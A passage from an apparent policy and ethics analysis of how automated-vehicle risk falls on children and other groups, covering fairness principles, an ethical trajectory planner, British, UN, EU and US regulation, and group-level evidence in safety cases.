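
The moral reason for a ceiling such as HSE's is that some risks are too high to impose on anybody, whatever others gain. A ceiling also gives an engineer a definite number to meet, unlike the appeal to an "equitable social system".

It is hard to decide where to set a limit on risk. Children face 2.4 injuries per million hours with design A, 2.0 with human drivers, 1.6 with design B and 0.8 with design C. A limit of 2.5 would allow all three designs, 1.8 would allow B and C, and 1.5 would allow only C. Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, argues that theories of rights provide no way to choose such a limit. Under these theories, stealing even a penny traditionally violates someone's rights, so it is hard to explain why a small enough chance of killing her does not. The limit has to be based on something else, such as the risk society already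 tolerates or what engineers can achieve.

A ceiling can also backfire when no available option meets it. If the city could choose only between human drivers and design B, a ceiling of 1.5 would rule out B and leave children with human drivers, who are more dangerous to them. So a ceiling needs a second rule for that situation, such as requiring the city to take the safest available option and keep working to meet the ceiling.

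### Equal risk, and the objection from levelling down

Compared with human drivers, Design B lowers injuries to adults by a third and injuries to children by a fifth. Making everyone safer and making risk more equal are different demands, and B meets the first, but whether it meets the second depends on how equality is measured. The ratio of children's risk to adults' rises from 2.1 to 2.5, because adults gain proportionately more. The difference between the two risks shrinks slightly, from 1.05 to 0.97 injuries per million hours, so a company could truthfully report that B makes risk either more or less equal.

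In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey argues that equal risk should be the default. Under his principle of Fair Risk Distribution, companies should program automated vehicles to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. His main worry is that if automated cars are expensive at first and always protect their own occupants, richer people will be able to buy more safety and shift some of the danger onto people in older cars.

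Bonnefon and colleagues make a similar request in recommendation 5, with a measure that suits this example. They ask researchers to look for road users who suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road, and suggest that manufacturers then calibrate vehicles to reduce strong disparities. If cyclists are such a group, a car might slow down near them or give them more room, even if other people get less. Other possible cases they mention are wheelchair users and young children, whose movements are hard to predict. In their view, this would correct an inequality without valuing a cyclist's safety above anyone else's.

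A well-known objection to equality, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection, is that two groups can be made equal by harming the better-off one. Suppose the company deliberately made design B more dangerous for adults until they faced the same risk as children, 1.6 injuries per million hours. The ratio of the two risks would be 1.0, but the design would injure 152 adults a year instead of 60, and still injure 8 children. If equality is good in itself, the objection goes, this change must be good in at least one way, which seems absurd when it helps nobody.

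Some egalitarians accept that conclusion. Larry Temkin, for example, holds that a situation can be worse in some respect without being worse for anybody. On this view the degraded design is fairer but still a terrible idea, because fairness is only one of the things that matter. The view is consistent, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding how much harm a fairer outcome is worth.

Berkey avoids the objection by giving the reduction of total injuries and deaths priority over equality when the two conflict. He expects few conflicts, because people don't know in advance which position they will be in when a dangerous situation arises. The same person may be a cyclist at risk one day and a passenger the next, so a car that minimises total harm will usually spread the risk fairly evenly too. That seems right for many encounters between vehicles, but it doesn't hold for a detector that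 is worse at finding children, because a child is exposed to that weakness every time. The two aims then do conflict in the choice between designs A and C, and Berkey's priority rule would select A, the least equal of the four options. His principle therefore protects children less than its name suggests, unless one of his exceptions applies.

The recommendations of Bonnefon and colleagues limit levelling down in a different way. Helping one group must not raise the harm to another above its current baseline, which rules out the design that injures 152 adults. This limit alone would allow a company to degrade design C until it injured 76 adults instead of 70, with no benefit to the 4 children, because adults would still be safer than with human drivers. But all the examples in recommendation 5 reduce the vulnerable group's own risk, so a sensible reading allows extra harm to adults only if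 children benefit from it.

Checking for equality may be more useful for raising questions than for deciding whether a design passes. A ratio of 2.5 is no reason to refuse design B if the alternative is human drivers, who would injure two more children and 30 more adults a year. But it is a reason to ask whether the company could have done more for children at a reasonable cost. Berkey responds similarly to the claim that everyone gains. He would accept an unequal improvement if the alternative were no improvement, but not if another option brought at least as much benefit and shared it more fairly.

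### Priority to those at greatest risk

Parfit himself responded to levelling down by dropping equality as a goal and giving extra weight to benefits for the people who are worst off. On this view, harming adults achieves nothing, because it leaves children no better off. A stricter version, maximin, is usually traced to John Rawls's theory of justice. Its only aim is to make the worst position as good as possible.

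Applied strictly to group risk, maximin can justify a small reduction in the highest group's risk even when it causes many more injuries in another group. Suppose a change to design C lowered injuries to children from 4 a year to 3.9 and raised injuries to adults from 70 to 74. The highest group risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.78, so the change would count as an improvement under maximin, even though every ten years it would injure forty more adults and only one fewer child.

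Giving children's injuries a finite extra weight avoids this. Design A has the lowest weighted total if an injury to a child counts for less than 3.75 times an injury to an adult, and design C has the lowest if it counts for more. Design B is never the best of the three, although it beats A once the weight exceeds 5. Human drivers would become preferable to design A only if one child's injury counted for more than 25 adults'. The right weight is a moral choice that no calculation can supply, but these thresholds let people see what they would have to believe to prefer each design.

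### The tests inside a car's software

Engineers have also tried to build several of these principles into the software that chooses a car's path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that repeatedly generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would pose to every road user the car has detected. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical model based on American crash records uses factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact to estimate the harm, with separate versions for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists.

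The planner rejects any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, if a better one exists. This is a ceiling with the fallback rule that ceilings need. Among the remaining paths it picks the one with the lowest cost, which includes comfort and progress towards the destination as well as risk. The risk part is:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

The weights w set how much each principle counts.

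- J_B is the average risk to everyone in the scene, so it stands for least total harm.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it stands for equality.
- J_M is based on the greatest harm that anyone in the scene could suffer, however improbable. It stands for the worst-off, although the person who could suffer the greatest harm may not be the one at greatest risk.
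- J_R reduces the weight given to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, weighting all the principles equally except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each type of road user, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more. The results for simulated accidents were less clear. Harm to other road users was similar with the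 ethical and selfish planners, but there were few accidents.

The result suggests that protecting people outside the car need not add much to the passengers' risk. But the formula can cause levelling down. Suppose a passenger's risk is 1 and a cyclist's is 5, in millionths. The average is 3 and the difference is 4, so with equal weights they add up to 7. On another path the passenger's risk is 3 and the cyclist's is still 5. The average is then 4 and the difference is 2, which add up to 6. If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner chooses the second, although it is more dangerous for the passenger and no safer for the cyclist. The equal weights cause this problem, and giving the difference less than half the weight of the average removes it. The example doesn't show whether the problem affected any path in the simulations.

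Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report that the planner set off a debate in which critics said some of its principles could directly conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues had presented their weights as an example and wanted society to decide the real ones. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, later derived weights from participants' preferences in an experiment. That is better than leaving the choice to a programmer, but a majority could still prefer weights that are unfair to a minority.

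A more basic limitation for the children in the running example is that the planner can only distribute risk among people the car has detected. A child the detector misses doesn't appear in the average, the comparison of pairs or the search for the greatest harm, so even perfect weights would not protect her. The harm model also leaves out age on purpose, in line with ethics committees that object to ranking people by personal characteristics. That objection is a good reason not to let a car choose its victims by age, but it doesn't rule out measuring injuries by age afterwards, which is the only way to find out whether apparently neutral software is worse for children.

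### Benefit, consent and existing disadvantage

Berkey thinks it matters who benefits from the cars, which the tests so far have ignored. People who choose to ride in cars create a danger for their own convenience, while a pedestrian endangers nobody merely by using the street. He therefore finds it plausible that riders should bear more of the danger where possible, and suggests that a car may be forbidden to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. This could reverse his preference for design A. If the extra adults injured under design C were mostly passengers and the children it spared were pedestrians, Berkey would have a reason to favour C despite its higher total.

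Shifting risk from other road users to passengers may also add fairly little to the passengers' risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenes with a planner that gave equal weight to the car's risk and to the risk as other road users would see it. Compared with a planner that considered only the car's view, this planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that ignored the car's view did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. The researchers had to set by hand how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements, and the figures depend on that setting, so they are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

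Berkey also considers whether people who switch to safer cars have earned a larger share of the safety. He would say they have if everyone could switch equally easily, but not if access depends on money. Young children are in a weaker position than poorer drivers because they can't decide to switch at all. So is a wheelchair user if the taxis can't carry her chair.

Lack of consent doesn't by itself make a risk unacceptable. Hardly anyone on a pavement has agreed to the traffic beside it, and if consent were necessary, human driving would be unacceptable too. But adults can vote, complain to the council or take another route, while children mostly depend on others to do so for them. The people who impose the risk therefore can't treat a child's silence as acceptance, though this doesn't give children a veto.

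The test of no group worse off uses the risk a group already bears as a baseline, while recommendation 5 of Bonnefon and colleagues is to put that risk right. The two are compatible, since the test sets a minimum and the recommendation sets a goal beyond it. Wheelchair users already die as pedestrians at a higher rate than other people, so a promise only not to increase their risk would do little for fairness.

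Age differs from disability in a way that favours design A, because most children become adults. If the cars stayed as they are, a person who spent 5% of her hours near traffic as a child and 95% as an adult would face 48% less lifetime risk with design A than with human drivers. This strengthens the case that the system works to her advantage, which is what Hansson asks. But a child who is badly injured at seven may never get this benefit, and she has longer to live with the injury. The argument also fails for any group that people don't grow out of, so an unequal risk to people with a lifelong disability is harder to excuse than an equally large one to children.

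None of this justifies design A while B and C are available, because both improve on human drivers without making children worse off. The choice between B and C is closer. Compared with B, design C injures four fewer children and ten more adults a year, or 2.5 more adults for each child spared. Children's small share of the benefits, their lack of a say and their higher existing risk are all reasons to give their injuries more weight than adults', but reasonable people could disagree about whether that weight should be more or less than 2.5 times as much. A company that chooses B should therefore have to say that it considered C, and explain why it judged that the extra protection for children did not justify the additional injuries to adults.

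## What do laws and regulators require?

UN, EU and American rules for driverless cars mostly concern the overall level of safety. Great Britain plans to go further by requiring ministers to consider the risk to each group of road users before they authorise a driverless car. But the draft wording could still let a minister approve a car that is more dangerous for children than today's drivers are.

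### The Law Commissions' proposals

The British rules began with the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They consulted three times between 2018 and 2021 and made 75 recommendations, which they summarised in *Automated Vehicles* (2022).

Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers, and the Commissions reported that people saw a positive risk balance as the minimum. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders also asked that no existing group of road users face greater risks than it does now. The Commissions agreed that this was important and expected the official safety standard to include a requirement not to increase risks for vulnerable road users. They left the level of the standard to ministers because they considered acceptable risk a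 political question.

The Commissions also proposed that the company putting a vehicle forward submit a safety case with an equality impact assessment, showing how it had avoided treating people unequally because of a protected characteristic. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. The Commissions worried, for example, that a company might run too few tests with wheelchairs, or that its vehicle might not recognise a wide enough range of pedestrians. A senior person at the company would sign the safety case and could face criminal sanctions for not taking due care to ensure it was correct and complete.

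The assessment was meant to help the Secretary of State for Transport, who authorises vehicles, comply with the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public authorities to have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. It does not apply to a car company applying for authorisation, but the Secretary of State would find it hard to carry out without the company's test results.

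Much of the industry accepted the idea. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the last round of responses, reports that the most common suggestion about the equality duty was that companies should deal with equality in the safety case. The developer Five AI wanted a minimum set of tests for unacceptable bias, and suggested first finding out which characteristics, such as skin colour, size or clothing, affect the risk. The safety charity RoSPA asked for tests with people in robes and skirts, in case a system recognises pedestrians by their leg movements. Later tests on street images supported that concern, since detectors missed people far more often when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden.

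Another developer, Wayve, urged regulators to take a "pragmatic" view of the duty, because new companies would need to start with the passengers who were easiest or most profitable to serve. This argument was about access to transport. It doesn't carry over to collisions, because a company's vehicles will encounter wheelchair users on the street even if the company reasonably postpones a service for some passengers.

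### What the Automated Vehicles Act requires

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and the minister must prepare a Statement of Safety Principles to guide that judgement. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without these vehicles.

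Neither aim mentions groups. The sections on authorisation don't require an equality impact assessment either, although ministers could add one through regulations. The Statement was supposed to provide the protection. A briefing by PACTS (2024), a road safety council that advises Parliament, noted that in papers accompanying the Bill, the government promised a principle on equality and fairness to ensure that automated vehicles did not adversely affect vulnerable road users.

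The Statement will have limited legal force. The first version takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until it does. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a future government could change the protection for groups without winning a vote.

When judging whether a vehicle is safe enough, the minister must have "particular regard" to the Statement. Duties like this normally require serious consideration but not a particular result. A minister who ignored evidence of a higher risk to children would be open to challenge in court, but the challenge would probably be much weaker if the minister had considered the evidence and given good reasons for authorising the vehicle anyway.

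Once vehicles are in use, the minister must report every year on how they are performing and whether this is consistent with the Statement's principles. If a vehicle no longer meets the safety test, the minister can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The minister may also consider the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction, according to a statement to Parliament, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026).

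The Act does not require the annual report to give separate figures for each group, but it lets ministers make companies collect and share information, so ministers could demand those figures. For a small group, whether they do may matter as much as the wording of the principles, because ministers can't act on a difference that nobody has measured.

### What the call for evidence found

In June 2025 the government invited views on what the Statement should contain. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question about a principle on equality and fairness, 85% wanted one and 10% did not. Many respondents also said that automated vehicles should benefit every group of road users, rather than improve the average while some people gained nothing or became less safe.

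These percentages don't measure public opinion, since the respondents chose to take part and 65 of the 80 were organisations. The department classed none of those organisations as a disability group, which is a serious gap in a consultation about fairness, even if some of the 11 safety and road user groups may have spoken for disabled people. The charity Guide Dogs and the government's advisers on transport for disabled people had both responded to the Law Commissions' earlier consultation.

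Opponents of the principle argued, among other things, that fairness has nothing to do with road safety. This objection has some force against the broadest versions of the principle, since a few respondents wanted the principle to cover fair pricing, service in neglected areas or even the decarbonisation of transport. But the objection fails against a principle about collisions, because a car that detects children later than adults has a safety problem.

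Others objected that the principles should protect all citizens. A principle that protected each person would leave little to argue about, but a target for everyone together can be met while children become less safe, as in the example of design A. Still others said that the forthcoming UN regulation already dealt with equality, so another rule would add complexity without making anyone safer. That depends on how precisely the regulation protects particular groups, and its general safety standard doesn't distinguish between groups.

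The department also asked about the safety of people with protected characteristics. Respondents mentioned children's height, wheelchairs, guide dogs and unusual ways of moving. Several also pointed to facial recognition systems that do badly on non-white faces. That comparison is weak because recognising whose face is in a picture is a different task from detecting that someone is in the road. Some respondents acknowledged little direct evidence about automated vehicles.

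On monitoring, many respondents wanted figures for deaths and serious injuries split by type of road user, and some also wanted the protected characteristics of the people involved. A few suggested measuring how well vehicles detect different kinds of people. A couple saw no need to treat automated vehicles differently from other vehicles, and warned that figures without context could mislead the public. That risk is a good reason to publish exposure figures alongside the injury figures rather than leave the injury figures out.

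### What would count as a "disproportionate" increase?

The draft Statement came out on 17 June 2026, in a consultation document with the same main title as the Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The sixth of the Statement's ten principles is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

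The word "disproportionate" makes this weaker than the Department for Transport's own explanation in the same document, which states that the overall improvement "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups". The department's earlier *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* used almost the same words. It also raised the stricter idea that the use of the vehicles should not place anyone at greater risk than the overall population.

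The difference shows up in the invented city from the previous sections, where human drivers injure 90 adults and 10 children a year. Design A would injure 40 adults and 12 children, design B 60 and 8, and design C 70 and 4.

| Wording | Design A | Designs B and C |
|---|---|---|
| No greater risks to particular groups (Law Commissions, 2022) | Fail | Pass |
| Nobody at greater risk than the overall population (call for evidence, 2025) | Fail | Fail |
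| No improvement at any group's expense (consultation, 2026) | Fail | Pass |
| No disproportionate increase in risk to any group (draft principle 6, 2026) | Unclear | Pass |

Taken literally, the 2025 idea is almost impossible to satisfy, because whenever groups face different risks, at least one group's risk is above the average. Even design C fails, because children's risk is 0.80 injuries per million hours and the average is 0.74. The department presumably meant something looser, since it asked only for "general consideration" of the point, and the idea does not appear in the draft Statement.

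Principle 6 is unclear about design A because "disproportionate" has at least two ordinary meanings. One is "too large to be justified by the benefits". Design A injures two more children but 50 fewer adults, and a minister could conclude that the gain is large enough to justify the increase. British law often uses proportion this way. The Equality Act, for example, allows some rules that disadvantage a protected group if they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. With this meaning, principle 6 comes close to the test of least total harm, with some extra caution about who is harmed.

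"Disproportionate" can also mean falling more heavily on one group than on others. Design A fails under this reading because it raises children's risk by 20% and lowers adults' risk by 56%. Any increase in one group's risk would be disproportionate if everyone else became safer, so Principle 6 would be almost the same as the rule that no group may be worse off.

The principle's heading supports the second meaning, because a car that injures more children does not improve road safety "for all". The department's remark about not improving safety at any group's expense also supports it. But the word "disproportionate" would be unnecessary if the drafters wanted to forbid every increase, and a company's lawyer would surely argue this.

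Under either meaning, the principle restricts only increases in risk. Design B would pass because it lowers children's risk, even though children would gain less than adults. A car that made children 1% safer and adults 90% safer would also pass. The draft therefore gives a minister little reason to ask whether the company could have built something more like design C.

The drafters may have wanted to avoid blocking a large improvement because of a tiny rise in one group's risk. The department could allow for that by stating how large a rise it would tolerate and what would justify it. Under the current draft, the minister would decide both questions case by case.

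### Compared with which drivers?

An increase also has to be measured from a baseline, and principle 6 doesn't specify one. The Act suggests two, because one of its aims compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers, and the other compares road safety with what it would be without them, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Principle 10 is closer to the stricter comparison, since it calls for data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules.

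The choice can change which design looks acceptable. In the earlier example, removing the harm done by drunk drivers left a baseline of 60 injured adults and 9 injured children, a total of 69. Design C, which protects children best, has 10 more injured adults than that baseline and a total of 74, so it would fail the overall standard. Design B, with a total of 68, would only just pass.

A strict baseline is therefore not always better for the group that most needs protection. One solution would be to use careful drivers as the standard for the total and today's traffic as the floor for each group. Design C would still fail the first test, so the company would have to make it safer for adults as well, but it would not count as a danger to children.

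The Statement also needs to specify whose cars are being compared. Ministers will authorise particular vehicles or types of vehicle, but the annual report will cover the performance of authorised vehicles in general. If one manufacturer's cars put cyclists at greater risk and another's made cyclists much safer, the combined figures could hide the increased risk.

### Which groups count?

"Any group of road users" could cover every group, or only types of road user such as pedestrians and cyclists. The department's explanations suggest the narrower reading. The call for evidence proposed to apply the principle to the outcomes of "different groups of road users, for example, cyclists and pedestrians", and treated the effects on people with protected characteristics as a question to explore. The 2026 consultation uses the same examples.

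If that reading prevails, principle 6 would not protect children from design A as long as pedestrians overall became safer. It also would not rule out a detector that was worse at finding wheelchair users or people with darker skin.

Principle 7 fills part of the gap. Under it, vehicles should interact safely with all road users and be considerate around people who are more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. But this is a standard of behaviour, and principle 7 sets no limit on anyone's risk. A car might give plenty of room to the children it detects in time, but detect others too late.

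The consultation document also gives two descriptions of the people who deserve special care under principle 7. One passage refers to those "most at risk of collision", and the draft Statement to those most at risk "in the event of a collision". The two descriptions cover different people. An 85-year-old may be no more likely to be hit than a 30-year-old but much more likely to die if hit. Someone the software often fails to detect is more likely to be hit, but may be no frailer than anyone else. The draft Statement's wording leaves out the second person, although the consultation makes clear that its list of examples is not complete.

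Race and sex do not appear in either principle. They are covered only if "any group" is read in its widest sense, or through the separate public sector equality duty. The simplest fix would be to add a sentence to principle 6 stating that its groups include people who share a protected characteristic, which would cover age, disability, race and sex.

### Why the department refused a numerical target

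The department turned down suggestions for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and it points out that crash rates vary by road type and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. It also notes that injuries become known only after vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

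These are good arguments against requiring a company to prove in advance how many people its cars will injure, and they apply even more strongly to small groups. They are much weaker against requirements based on things a company can measure beforehand. An engineer can test at what distance a car detects a child, an adult and a wheelchair user, and a minister could set a minimum detection distance for each without predicting injuries.

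The department prefers to judge behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and keeping control of the vehicle. It assumes that road safety will improve overall if individual vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers. That seems plausible on average, but whether it holds for each group depends on whom the car meets during its tests. British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and an ordinary drive through a town might include dozens of adult pedestrians but no one in a wheelchair.

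### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a response. It plans to put the Statement before Parliament in 2027 and to have the wider framework in place in the second half of that year, so the wording of principle 6 can still change.

The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, supports the draft but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. "Disproportionate" is an obvious term to define. Companies should want a definition as much as children's charities do, because it is hard to design a car to meet a limit that a minister will interpret afterwards.

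Driverless taxis may arrive in London before these questions are settled. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that companies hoped to launch passenger services that year. They would need a government permit, which requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London. It also noted that the vehicles on trial could not carry wheelchair users.

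Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but has not given a date. That guidance could require safety evidence for each group before the national Statement exists. Such a requirement would be a modest but useful test of whether companies can supply that evidence.

### The United Nations, the European Union and the United States

The UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, sets much the same overall standard as Britain does. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free from unreasonable risk. The Department for Transport expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers will have to submit a structured safety case, explain their test methods and report on how their vehicles perform in use.

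The UN standard refers to one imaginary driver and one level of safety. A regulator could still interpret "unreasonable risk" as including a high risk to one group, because the engineering definition depends on society's moral concepts. The call for evidence suggested that the British Statement might help interpret "unreasonable risk". If so, a clear principle 6 could affect how British officials read safety cases written for the UN rules.

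The European Union has regulated fully automated vehicles since 2022 under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers choose and defend their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. Because that figure counts all deaths together, a vehicle could meet it while putting some groups at greater risk than others. Under the regulation, however, avoidance strategies in an emergency should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. If a vehicle can't avoid endangering someone's life, its software must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

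The ban on weighing people against each other prohibits a car from choosing its victims by age or sex, but it doesn't cover a car that unintentionally detects one age group later than another.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules on biased data, but they don't yet apply directly to manufacturers of driverless cars. The Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to use training and test data that are sufficiently representative, and to examine the data for biases that could affect people's health and safety or lead to discrimination. A car company under that duty would have to ask whether its images included enough children. However, the Act largely exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI in vehicles.

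By contrast, American federal law does not require government approval before a new car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lamps. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving. None of these rules creates a specific duty towards children or disabled pedestrians.

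Yet NHTSA has acted on risks to children without such a duty, by investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses and for how one of them drove near a school. NHTSA could act because the danger was visible. The cars had broken a well-known traffic law or hit a child in front of witnesses. A slight delay in detecting every child in a city would leave no such evidence, and an agency that relies on reported defects might never notice it.

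States add their own conditions. Arizona asks mainly for a company's assurance that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if something fails. California requires permits, and its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, adopted goals in 2020 that include better transport for disabled people and disadvantaged communities. These goals concern who can use a driverless taxi, so a service that carries wheelchair users as passengers could fully meet them even if it is worse at detecting wheelchair users than other pedestrians.

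| Jurisdiction | Overall criterion | Duty towards groups | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain (planned) | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and better road safety overall | Draft principle against disproportionate increases in any group's risk; equality duty on the minister | Evidence for authorisation and an annual public report; no breakdown by group required so far |
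| United Nations | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk | None in the general safety standard | Safety case, evidence on test methods and reports from vehicles in use |
| European Union | No unreasonable risk; one death per 10 million hours as an indicative figure | Account for vulnerability when avoiding collisions; no weighing of lives by personal characteristics | Evidence for the manufacturer's own criteria; the AI Act's data rules do not apply directly |
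| United States, federal | Compliance with equipment standards and no defects that pose an unreasonable risk | No specific duty | Reports of certain crashes |
| California | The state must be satisfied that the vehicles are safe on public roads | Goals on access for disabled people and disadvantaged communities | Crash reports and data on driverless passenger services, including wheelchair-accessible trips |

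## How can a safety case show the risk to each group?

Under most current rules, the manufacturer decides whether its safety case covers particular groups. If it does, the evidence can go in the claims about each hazard, in the acceptance criterion at the top of the case, or in a separate ethical argument that draws on the safety case.

| Where groups appear | What a reviewer can see | How it can fail |
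|---|---|---|
| Claims for each group under each hazard | The point between detection and injury at which a group fares worse | Every claim passes, but nobody adds up the group's total risk |
| A group condition in the acceptance criterion | Whether each group's total risk is acceptable | The claims below it contain no evidence about the group |
| A separate ethical argument | Who gains, who bears the risk and why the company chose this design | It relies on figures that nobody split by group |

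### Claims for each group under each hazard

One hazard is that the car fails to detect a pedestrian early enough to stop. An ordinary safety case might cover this with a single claim about pedestrians. A company could instead make separate claims for adults, children and wheelchair users, each with its own test results. With separate claims, the engineers in the first section's example would have seen that the detector missed one child in thirty and no adults, and would have known what to repair.

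Claims at this level can also cover the images from which a detector learns. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government, drafted the recommendations in the UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). Five of them deal with bias and the distribution of risk:

- Recommendation 20: the safety case should report how well the training data fit the operating domain, and a substantial change to the domain should require a new report.
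- Recommendation 21: if the training data distinguish between categories such as children and adults, the company should acknowledge this in the safety case and try to prevent unfair consequences.
- Recommendation 22: if the car itself distinguishes between groups while driving, for example to give wheelchair users more room, the company should report this so that outsiders can examine it.
- Recommendation 23: once the cars are in service, companies should help independent researchers to study emerging risks and biases.
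- Recommendation 24: the regulator should collect data on fairness and safety, and should be able to order a recall or withdraw authorisation if nothing else solves a serious problem.

Recommendation 20 is useful, but training data can match the mix of pedestrians on the streets and still produce a poor detector. Children made up about 3% of the pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled. If children make up the same share of a city's pedestrians, training images with that share match the city, but the detector may need far more examples of children to find them as reliably as adults.

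AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, deals with this better because developers start from what the detector has to achieve. They write safety requirements for it, such as the distance at which it must find a pedestrian, and then work out what data it needs. The data requirements come under four headings. For children at night, they might be:

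- Relevance: the images come from cameras mounted as they are on the car.
- Completeness: the images show small children at every distance that matters, with and without street lighting, in full view and half hidden.
- Accuracy: the people labelling the images have not overlooked small, dark figures.
- Balance: there are enough children for the detector to learn from, even if that means a larger share than on the street.

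Developers also hold back some data for a final check. But AMLAS doesn't list the groups to consider, so a team that never thinks of wheelchair users can still meet every requirement it has written.

A group's total risk can also be too high even when the claim about each hazard is true. Suppose a company limits serious injuries to children to 0.4 per million hours from late detection, 0.4 from wrong predictions of where they will walk, and 0.4 from turns at junctions. If its overall limit for children is 1.0, all three claims can be true while the total is 1.2.

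### A group condition in the acceptance criterion

The top claim of a safety case is usually that the residual risk is acceptable. A company can define "acceptable" to mean that the total risk meets its target and the risk to each listed group, such as children, stays within a limit. Choosing that limit is the moral question discussed earlier. Whatever the limit, someone has to add up the risk to children from every hazard, and a low total can no longer compensate for a high risk to them.

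Favarò and colleagues quote UL 4600 as defining "acceptable" to mean sufficient to achieve "the overall item risk" determined in the safety case, where the item is the product. A company could include limits for groups when it determines that risk, but the definition doesn't require it to. Loba and colleagues add that the standard contains criteria for judging a safety case but no requirements for how to construct the argument.

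Waymo's published approach has no dimension for who is at risk, although it could account for groups in several ways. Favarò and colleagues combine criteria for totals with criteria for single events, because totals alone can hide some forms of risk. One such event could be a child stepping out between parked cars. They also cite injury models that take a person's age into account, and they check whether the evidence behind each claim is representative. None of this sets a limit on children's risk, because a car could pass every test involving a child and still encounter children far more often than the tests assumed. But the publication describes Waymo's method, not the safety case itself, so the company may have unreleased results by group.

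A company can also state a condition at the top of a safety case without supporting it for each group. It might claim that no group faces more risk than it does with human drivers, but support the claim only with injury figures for pedestrians as a whole. The reviewer therefore has to trace the condition to a test result for each group it covers.

### A separate ethical argument

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander start from a gap in ordinary safety cases. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that duty while distributing the risk differently. For example, a vehicle with a more sensitive detector misses fewer people but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which can cause other collisions. The safety case for either design could be sound without explaining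 why the company chose it.

They propose an "ethics assurance case" with five main claims:

1. The developers followed a suitable code of professional conduct, as audits and development records show.
2. The company has stated the ethical principles behind the car's behaviour, and these fit the law and what people expect where the car will drive. People may expect different behaviour near a school than on a motorway.
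3. The company has turned those principles into a "risk profile", which describes how it traded one risk against another, and then into design requirements.
4. Tests show that the car meets the ethical requirements.
5. The company watches for new behaviour that conflicts with the principles, and corrects it as far as is reasonably practicable.

The safety case supports the third claim with evidence that the design meets its requirements. The developers support the five claims in seven phases of work, from examining their own conduct to withdrawing the car from service. If the tests fail, they go back and revise the requirements. If a conflict appears on the road, they go back further and reconsider what people expect of the car.

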